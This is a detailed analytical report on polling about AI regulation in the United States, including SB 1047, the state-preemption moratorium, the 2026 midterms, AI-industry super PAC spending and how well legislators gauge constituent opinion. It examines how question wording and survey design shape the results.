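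YouGov's second question, which asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill, had a different weakness because it did not offer "not sure" as an answer. In response, 80% chose signing. Removing the unsure option added two points to the supporting side and eight to the opposing side. If nobody with an opinion switched, four out of five people who had been unsure chose rejection.

Rosenblatt wrote in his summary that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and eliminate jobs. The five questions he published could not support that conclusion because none of them asked about such a concern. Bold Decision had raised the concern itself in the text that respondents read before answering.

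He also reported that Californians wanted the federal government rather than the state to set AI policy, by 51% to 25%. AIPI had asked whether California should lead on regulation or avoid "overly harsh regulations" that could push companies out, and 57% chose the first and 16% the second. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. People could honestly give all these answers, since someone can prefer that the federal government lead and still want state rules.

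The Chamber's figures reached Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the full results, according to The American Prospect. Until the full results came out, a legislator's aide who saw the 46% opposition figure could not check what voters had read before answering.

### Polls on the 2025 moratorium

When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, polls again produced results that seemed to conflict. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 59% opposed including the moratorium in the budget bill. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, according to *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a list of polls compiled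 by Public Citizen, which also campaigns against preemption.

A larger share, 81%, agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% is the better measure of opposition because the statement includes an argument for its position, and people tend to say yes when asked whether they agree with something.

In a June survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, YouGov asked the plainest question of all, whether they supported or opposed legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had criticized the moratorium, sponsored the survey. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% were in favor and 27% were not sure. "Strongly oppose" was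 the most common answer, at 36%, followed by "not sure". YouGov gave respondents no arguments, such as the supporters' case that conflicting state rules could slow the United States in its competition with China.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports 71% support for "a single national development policy" and 29% for "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Morning Consult did not mention the moratorium or offer "not sure" as an answer to this question.

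The TechNet figure is consistent with the polls that found opposition to the moratorium. The moratorium would have stopped state rules without setting a federal standard, so someone could want one national policy and still oppose it. The same person might also want both levels of government to regulate AI, as 73% of Echelon's respondents did, but Morning Consult did not offer that answer. Others may have had no view, like the third of Annenberg's respondents who were unsure who should lead.

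Morning Consult asked its question twice, before and after a series of questions about the difficulty of coping with many state laws. Support for a single policy rose only from 71% to 76%. The first wording contrasted one policy with fifty, so it may already have persuaded most of the people whom the later questions could.

TechNet also overstated one result in its summary. Morning Consult had asked whether people agreed that state and local authorities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to spot security vulnerabilities and should not set national security standards. TechNet reported that 69% agreed that states do not have that capacity. It left out the word "may" and the part about national security standards, which many respondents may have agreed with because national security is usually a federal job.

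YouGov found similar opposition when it asked about a related proposal later that year. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* reports that 57% opposed using the annual defense bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. This similarity makes it less likely that the June result was a fluke, but it doesn't show what voters would think after hearing the other side.

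Campaigners have kept polling on preemption in 2026. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in Representative Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 58% opposed weakening the state's chatbot laws. The survey took place in mid-May, before he and Representative Trahan circulated their draft bill in June, so respondents could not have been judging its text. The two results are so close that respondents may have been reacting more to the idea of weaker laws than to the particular risk.

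### Designs that reduce the problem

One remedy is to give every respondent a fuller briefing that both sides have checked. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did this in a survey of 1,202 American adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Experts from each side reviewed the briefings for accuracy and balance, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

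The questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took about 20 minutes. One of its proposals would require the government or an independent tester to approve AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. They then read the proposal again and gave a final answer.

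Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, but 79% still favored the proposal. The most convincing opposing argument, at 69%, was that federal bureaucrats would insert their own bias into the tests. Since 69% and 79% add up to 148%, at least 48% of respondents found that argument convincing and favored the proposal anyway.

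This is stronger evidence of support than any single poll on SB 1047 provides, because respondents had read opposing arguments and found them reasonable. But the program did not ask for people's views before presenting the arguments, so it cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Each supporting argument came just before the opposing one, and respondents had no "not sure" option at the end. The respondents also came from online panels of volunteers, and only 7.9% of the people invited responded.

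The program told respondents that concerns about uncontrollable AI were "long term or hypothetical" and that other experts considered them exaggerated. It then asked about proposals that mostly dealt with decision-making software and deepfakes, none of which was an AI-risk bill. Support for testing loan software does not establish support for regulating a model on the grounds that it might help someone build a weapon.

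In a deliberative poll, participants are briefed on an issue and also discuss it with one another before answering. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider proposals in Colorado's AI law. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. If the participants and controls start out alike, a difference between their final answers shows the effect of reading and discussion. Small effects are hard to detect with groups this size, since even a simple random sample of 52 has a margin of error of almost 14 points.

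A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think of a bill if people had a weekend to study it. A legislator may find that a useful guide to good policy, but her constituents will not have studied the bill that closely when they vote.

Another remedy is to vary the proposal itself. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals with randomly assigned features. The random assignment lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

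The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, at similar length.

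People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The differences on who should write the rules and at what level were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap is smaller than it would be in a direct contest, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time.

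The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. American respondents preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, everyone reads the same introduction and the features vary at random, so a slanted introduction cannot produce the whole result. The labels can still bias the answers, because "people's safety" is concrete and personal while "technological innovation" is abstract, although the researchers tried to offset this with examples of both. Supporters of an AI-risk bill would also reject the choice between the two, because they usually argue that safety rules need not slow innovation. The experiment shows which goal people would put first,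 but not whether they would accept the drawbacks of a particular law.

A pollster could test a named bill the same way, by randomly assigning 500 people to read the Chamber's description of SB 1047 and another 500 to read AIPI's. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about six points, small enough to show whether wording alone could produce a 34-point gap. She could then vary only the fines, or only the number of jobs, to learn which details affected support.

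### What pollsters outside the fight found in 2026

News organizations and research centers without a bill to promote usually ask about principles rather than named bills. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters between May 15 and 18, 2026, drawing them at random from a national voter file rather than a volunteer panel. In that survey, 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public first, while 19% wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation. It was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to 77%.

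The 80% in the Fox News poll is much higher than the roughly 61% in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, even though both questions set safety against innovation. Some of the difference comes from the other countries in the experiment. But the Fox News respondents had only that tradeoff to consider, while participants in the experiment also weighed who would write the rules and where they would apply. People asked about a real bill have even more to weigh.

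The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone in October. Nearly seven in ten thought the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. The question made people choose between government and industry. Fox News let voters assign responsibility to both, and 54% gave a great deal to the technology industry, compared with 51% for the federal government. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican, told the Journal-Constitution that "both of them need to be accountable", an answer the Georgia question did not offer.

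The stated purpose of regulation also changes the result. In an August 2025 poll, 68% of Americans supported regulating AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that by October 2026, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. An advocate who describes an AI-risk bill as a defense against cyberattacks therefore appeals to a more widely shared fear than one who describes it as a way to prevent extinction.

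Voters who want regulation often doubt that government can do it well. In February 2026, 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so some respondents were probably judging the administration more than the government's technical ability.

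This distrust helps explain why Bold Decision's phrase "state bureaucrats" may have lowered support for SB 1047, and why the new oversight office was the bill's least popular provision in AIPI's July poll. Support also depends on how a poll describes the agency. In a national poll by the Harris Poll and HarrisX, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

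## Whether AI affects how people vote

A bill that two thirds of the public supports can still fail, because people can tell a pollster they support it without acting on that support. Voting against the bill hurts a legislator politically only if some of its supporters then vote for someone else, give money to a rival or back a challenger in a primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate.

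Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 66,000 support an AI-risk bill and 34,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would desert a legislator for voting no, she would lose 660 votes by doing so. If 4% of the opponents would desert her for voting yes, she would lose 1,360. Voting no is then safer for her, even though most of her district supports the bill. At these levels of support, this is true whenever supporters are less than about half as likely as opponents to change their vote over the bill (34/66 = 0.52). Probably few ordinary voters care that much about stopping an AI bill, but some companies and investors do, and they can pay for advertisements against her.

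Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the 2026 midterms. In a spring survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them put inflation among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, and 6% put AI or data centers.

### Measuring how much voters care

Pollsters measure how much an issue matters to voters with open-ended questions, lists of issues, questions about how a politician's position would affect a person's vote, and exit polls, which ask people who have voted what influenced them. How much AI appears to matter depends heavily on the method.

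| Question | Date | AI's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important issue in deciding a vote for Congress | October 2026 | Under 1% (AI and data centers) | Cato Institute |
| Importance of 11 issues | October 2026 | 10th, ahead of climate change | Cato Institute |
| Is each of 16 issues "very important" to your vote? | Published October 2026 | 44%, 11th; the economy got 84% | Pew Research Center |
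| Was AI a "crucial" factor in your vote? | October 19 to November 3, 2026 | About a quarter; about half said so of high prices | Boston 25 News |
| Were data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor? | November 2026 | 56% | Nazzaro and Frazin |

Open-ended questions are the strictest test of concern about AI because they don't mention it. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, "the most important problem facing this country today". In May 2026, 37% named an economic problem, including 15% who named the cost of living. This method can miss some concern about AI, because someone who fears being replaced by it may answer "jobs", which Gallup would count under unemployment.

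In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of respondents chose AI and data centers as the issue that mattered most in deciding their vote for Congress, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato is a libertarian think tank that prefers light regulation, so it has a reason to stress low figures, but AI also ranks low in polls by organizations without that interest.

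AI rates higher as a voting issue when pollsters name it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, one point below gun policy and one point above the size of the federal government. The share was 54% among voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% among those who preferred Republicans. But voters could give that rating to any number of the 16 issues. The percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important, and AI's share was below the average for all 16.

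A poll's list of issues can determine its result. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the issues in Gallup's pre-election poll, and Cato puts AI and data centers tenth of the eleven issues in that poll. The eight issues in Rasmussen Reports' February *Questions* (2026) did not include AI, so respondents could not choose it.

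Advocates often prefer to ask how a politician's position would change a person's vote, because the answers are much more dramatic. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against preemption, paid for a survey of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), when voters were asked about a Democrat in Congress who backed a bill to block state AI rules, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents answered that this made them less likely to support that member. About 15% of each group answered that it made them more likely to.

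These figures are a poor guide to how many votes a member would lose. "Less likely" can mean only slightly less likely, and some of the independents would never have voted for a Democrat anyway. Respondents also considered AI apart from other issues, as they did in the Tech Oversight Project's district surveys. The sponsor wanted Democratic leaders to fight preemption and released the poll while Congress was considering it. The poll is decent evidence that the position is unpopular, but weak evidence that any member would lose a seat over it.

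The same caution applies to a 2026 survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which advocates strong AI regulation. Roughly three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from committees backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Most candidates with such backing won in November, largely because they were running in safe seats. Voters who dislike a candidate's donors usually still prefer that candidate to the other party's.

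### Exit polls in 2025 and 2026

The AP Voter Poll surveyed more than 17,000 voters in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City for the November 2025 elections. About half of Virginia voters named the economy as the most important issue facing their state, 2 in 10 named healthcare, and fewer named education, immigration or crime, according to AP's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025).

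Some of those economic voters may have been thinking about AI's effect on their electricity bills. Fortune (2025) noted that Abigail Spanberger, who won the Virginia governorship, had called on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the power grid. Two Democrats, one of whom had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies, also unseated Republicans on the Georgia commission that sets utility rates. An exit poll would probably record a voter angry about AI's effect on electricity bills as a cost-of-living voter.

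About a quarter of voters in the 2026 AP Voter Poll called AI a crucial factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). A slim majority said the same of government corruption, and about half said it of high prices. About 6 in 10 thought AI would hurt society more than help it. The poll covered more than 100,000 voters and had a margin of error of 0.6 points.

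NBC's exit poll gave similar results for data centers, with 23% of respondents calling them crucial and another 33% a major factor, Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The two results probably do not confirm each other, because the research firm SSRS conducted the AP Voter Poll for a group of news organizations that included NBC and CBS, so the networks were most likely reporting the same interviews. News reports also disagree on whether the question concerned data centers alone or "AI and data centers", which matters a great deal to anyone citing the combined 56% in support of an AI-risk bill.

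The gap between 56% and less than 1% exists mostly because voters could call every issue a major factor but could choose only one as the most important. About 9 in 10 rated the cost of living at least a major factor. A legislator deciding whether a vote on AI could lose her the election should give more weight to the lower figure, although even 1% can decide a close race.

### Wide concern and little trust in either party

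In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought it was too fast. About 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

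Voters who care a great deal about AI will choose on other issues if they see no difference between the candidates on it. About 4 in 10 respondents told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own side would do better. Opinion of President Trump was clearer, with 67% disapproving of his handling of AI, but he was not on the ballot.

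Primary voters might be a more promising audience for advocates. In Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), a survey of 2,840 people, 71% of primary voters wanted regulation, compared with 59% of general-election voters and 50% of nonvoters. Verasight, a polling firm, concluded in its press release that this is "where policy pressure comes from", which goes further than its figures. People who vote in primaries follow politics closely and may hold firmer opinions on most subjects, and the survey does not show that they would choose a nominee because of AI.

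### Who spent money, and on whom

Much of the AI money in the 2026 campaign went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies, or people who got rich from them, funded super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state AI laws. The group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It backed Republican Jay Obernolte, the co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in his June primary,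 according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose the industry's groups.

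NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million, though the second figure is Public First's own. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

Both AI networks concentrated on primaries. They put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records summarized by HR NEWS. Leading the Future considered primaries the better place to make a candidate known and shape that candidate's approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The Intercept instead said the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt about data centers and AI.

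The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act in the state Assembly and the only candidate it had opposed. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with most votes counted.

That result is hard to read as a verdict on AI regulation. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Lasher was the favorite from the start, with endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul and at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had only made Bores better known, and Lasher disowned the AI committees on both sides in his victory speech. Still, other legislators could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI-risk bill may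 attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and the groups that paid for the ads may have intended them to.

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's committee, with two races uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count, and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. That is 85% against 59%, but a committee can raise its win rate by choosing easy races, and Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relayed a report in WIRED.

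The spending also did not reliably win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

The fight over Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, another large donor, distanced himself from the group in October.

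### What decided the November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and supporters of regulation soon claimed a share of the credit. AI or data centers had some part in these races:

| Race | How AI entered it | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign; Public First backed him | Rutinel (D) won | NDTV Profit; Miller and colleagues |
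| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown campaigned on unease about data centers | Brown (D) beat the Republican incumbent | Miller and colleagues |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centers | Hinojosa (D) beat the Republican incumbent | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham | Graham lost | Miller and colleagues |
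| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz in the primaries | Moskowitz (D) won | Miller and colleagues |
| Montana, 1st district, and North Carolina, 1st district | American Mission backed the Republicans | Both lost | Daily Caller News Foundation |

The results in the table follow party much more closely than position on AI. The Democrat Leading the Future backed in Florida won, while the Republicans it backed in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina lost. Public First also did better with Democrats, and several Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News. If voters had been rewarding support for AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than other Republicans in similar seats, but the published results do not include that comparison.

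Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was among the winners, so Congress will have at least two members who wrote state AI laws. They may influence what Congress does, regardless of why voters chose them.

The evidence that data centers affect how people vote is stronger. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting them. Cato objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. That is a good reason not to treat them as 40 independent verdicts from around the country. Still, the result is lopsided, and ballot measures are one of the few ways to vote on data centers without also choosing a party.

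It is harder to say whether anger about data centers also elected Democrats. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation questioned 1,000 American adults in August. Of those who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But some people may have turned against data centers because President Trump praised them, or may have disliked both Trump and data centers for another reason, such as rising prices. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities.

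In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-described Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet Republicans voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Pew's pre-election survey suggests one reason. Among voters who preferred Republican candidates, 44% disliked leaders who supported building data centers nearby, but 42% neither liked nor disliked this. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked it, and they had little need to switch parties. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, tried to neutralize the issue by saying the state would stop issuing new data center permits. He lost anyway, which could mean that voters didn't believe him or that they voted for other reasons.

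Prices and President Trump explain more of the 2026 midterm result than AI does. About two thirds of voters said his policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of those voters backed Democrats, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Those Democratic voters alone made up a little over half of all voters. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Voters who disliked both Trump's economic record and his support for AI would have voted the same way if AI had never come up.

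A more convincing test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centers with Democrats in similar districts who did not, to see whether the first group gained more ground since the last election. That comparison could still overstate the effect, because candidates would have chosen the issue where they expected it to work. On current evidence, the data center issue probably helped some Democrats slightly, most plausibly in Ohio and Texas. No one has identified a race that AI-risk policy decided.

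Votes against data centers also don't reliably indicate support for an AI-risk bill. When the August researchers asked people why they opposed data centers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would not address noise or water use.

Politicians may still act on the more dramatic interpretation of the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters' disapproval more than pro-AI spending. Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the result an "early tremor" of a larger political upheaval over AI.

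Fear of voters would lead to a law only if many Republicans shared it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, the number required to end debate on most bills, and the president can veto whatever passes. The group's side can block a bill with 41 senators, while its opponents need enough votes to end debate and override a veto.

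## What lawmakers know about AI and about their voters

Legislators often vote on AI bills without knowing much about the technology or what their voters think of it. Advocates try to inform them about both, usually in the same meeting. Researchers have measured legislators' knowledge of voter opinion far more carefully than their knowledge of AI, but on subjects such as guns and healthcare, not AI.

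### Who in the office follows AI

A British MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly help residents with problems such as housing or benefits. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four staffers, and some members of the House of Lords have none. These figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, the group that drafted Britain's superintelligence bill.

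American lawmakers have larger offices than MPs. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports that a House member may employ up to 18 full-time staff and a senator may have dozens. But a House member represents about 760,000 people and an MP about 105,000, so a House office has fewer staff per resident. The larger office can still assign one aide to technology, along with several other subjects, while a three-person office can rarely spare anyone.

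García Martínez and her colleagues briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

Some of the mistaken beliefs she encountered would affect how lawmakers vote. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Someone who believes that has little reason to support outside audits or incident reports, even if they understand the technology well.

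Her percentages are an advocate's impressions, not test results. The parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting, so they may have been more curious than their colleagues, or more aware that they needed help. The briefings ended more than a year before Alex Sobel brought the superintelligence bill to Parliament, so some members have probably learned more since.

### An early survey of local officials

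Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in US counties, cities and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT, reaching 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across both rounds, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed. The officials rated themselves, so the true share who were ready to make such decisions could be higher or lower.

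Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% in that year. The margin of error on the change is about six points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Officials who felt uninformed about AI still wanted rules for it, as did voters who could not name an AI law. Officials from the two parties gave similar answers about AI's risks but differed more over policy, so an advocate who convinces a Republican official that AI is dangerous may still have to convince him that government should respond.

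These results are a poor guide to what a state senator or congressional aide knows in late 2026. No state had an AI-risk law in 2023, and local officials do not vote on such laws. Their answers do show how fast politicians' views moved after one widely used product appeared.

### Who fills the gap

A legislator without an expert on staff relies on outsiders. Several British parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Congressional staffers can turn to Congress's own research agencies, as well as to think tanks, membership groups and trade associations.

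Democratic and Republican congressional offices differ in which outsiders they trust. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues emailed a survey to the chief of staff and legislative director in every congressional office. These aides gather information for the office and recommend how the member should vote. Among Democratic staffers, 49% called information from unions extremely or very important to their advice, compared with 7% of Republicans. For information from party leaders, the figures were 55% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. An AI-risk bill needs Republican votes to pass the Senate, and a union's endorsement would probably do little to win them.

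The researchers also tested whether campaign donors shape staffers' views. Few staffers would admit this directly, so the researchers used a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list apply to them. Half the staffers saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative, who might have given them "a new perspective about a policy" in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign.

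Staffers with the short list chose 2.84 items on average, and those with the long list chose 3.30. The difference implies that about 45% of staffers had gained a new perspective from a donor group, but with a standard error of 0.27, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8% to 98%. The experiment suggests that donors influence some staffers but doesn't show how many.

The question was also milder than the researchers' summary, which describes staffers who changed their opinion after a contribution. An aide can learn something from a donor's lobbyist without being swayed by the donation. Most of the AI money described in the previous section went through super PACs, which cannot give to candidates directly, so its effect on staff may differ.

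### Guessing what the district thinks

Legislators have better sources on their own districts than on AI. They live and campaign there and receive messages from residents. Even so, they make large mistakes about what residents want.

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, analyzed 3,765 surveys of state legislative politicians from 2012 and 2014. In October 2014 they wrote to candidates for state legislatures, including sitting members, and about a fifth, more than 1,800, answered. Each respondent estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with each of five statements, such as "Ban assault rifles."

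To find the right answers, Broockman and Skovron used a national survey of 56,200 people, matching respondents to legislative districts mainly by ZIP code. They first compared averages across all the districts where a politician had replied. They then estimated opinion in each district with a statistical model that predicts each demographic group's views and weights them by the group's share of the district's population. Both methods gave similar results. The table shows the averages.

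| Statement | Actual support | Politicians' estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 points |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 points |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −9 points |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 points |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 points |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
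| Employers may refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 points |

Politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they were on all seven issues, underestimating support for the five liberal positions and overestimating it for the two conservative ones. The average error was about 13.5 points, or about 10 excluding the question on background checks. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. They were good at judging how their district compared with others, but nearly all of them gave estimates that were too conservative.

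Sitting legislators, candidates who won, and candidates in very close races also made the error. It appeared in both parties but was larger among Republicans. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that residents opposed it by three to one.

Politicians may have been less wrong about background checks than the table suggests. In 2016 Maine's voters rejected a ballot measure to extend background checks, and Nevada's approved one by less than a percentage point. People who agree with a short statement in a survey may vote against a detailed law after hearing opponents' advertisements. A politician who estimated support at 48% was wrong about the survey but close to those election results. Similarly, a legislator who doubts a favorable poll on an AI-risk bill may be predicting how people would vote after a well-funded campaign against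 it.

### Why staff get it wrong

The congressional staffers in the 2016 survey made worse estimates than the state politicians. More than 80% said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. They then estimated support in their state or district for five policies on which Congress had recently considered bills. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

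The researchers estimated that support for carbon limits ranged from 50% to 82% across districts, while staffers' guesses on the five policies ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers' carbon estimates could be off by about seven points, but 72% of the staffers who answered that question missed by more than that. Within each party, staffers in more supportive districts seldom gave higher estimates, so most could not rank their district correctly.

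The survey drew responses from 101 people in 91 offices, or 9.6% of those invited, and 54% of them worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior staffers. The sample is too small to give precise percentages. But staffers who answer a policy survey are not obviously worse informed than those who ignore it, and errors this large are unlikely to be due to who replied.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to explain the staffers' errors. The average respondent had worked in Congress for nine years, but more experienced staffers were no more accurate. Those who expected close races did only slightly better. On background checks, a staffer who expected the member to win by only two points still misjudged constituent opinion by about 43 points.

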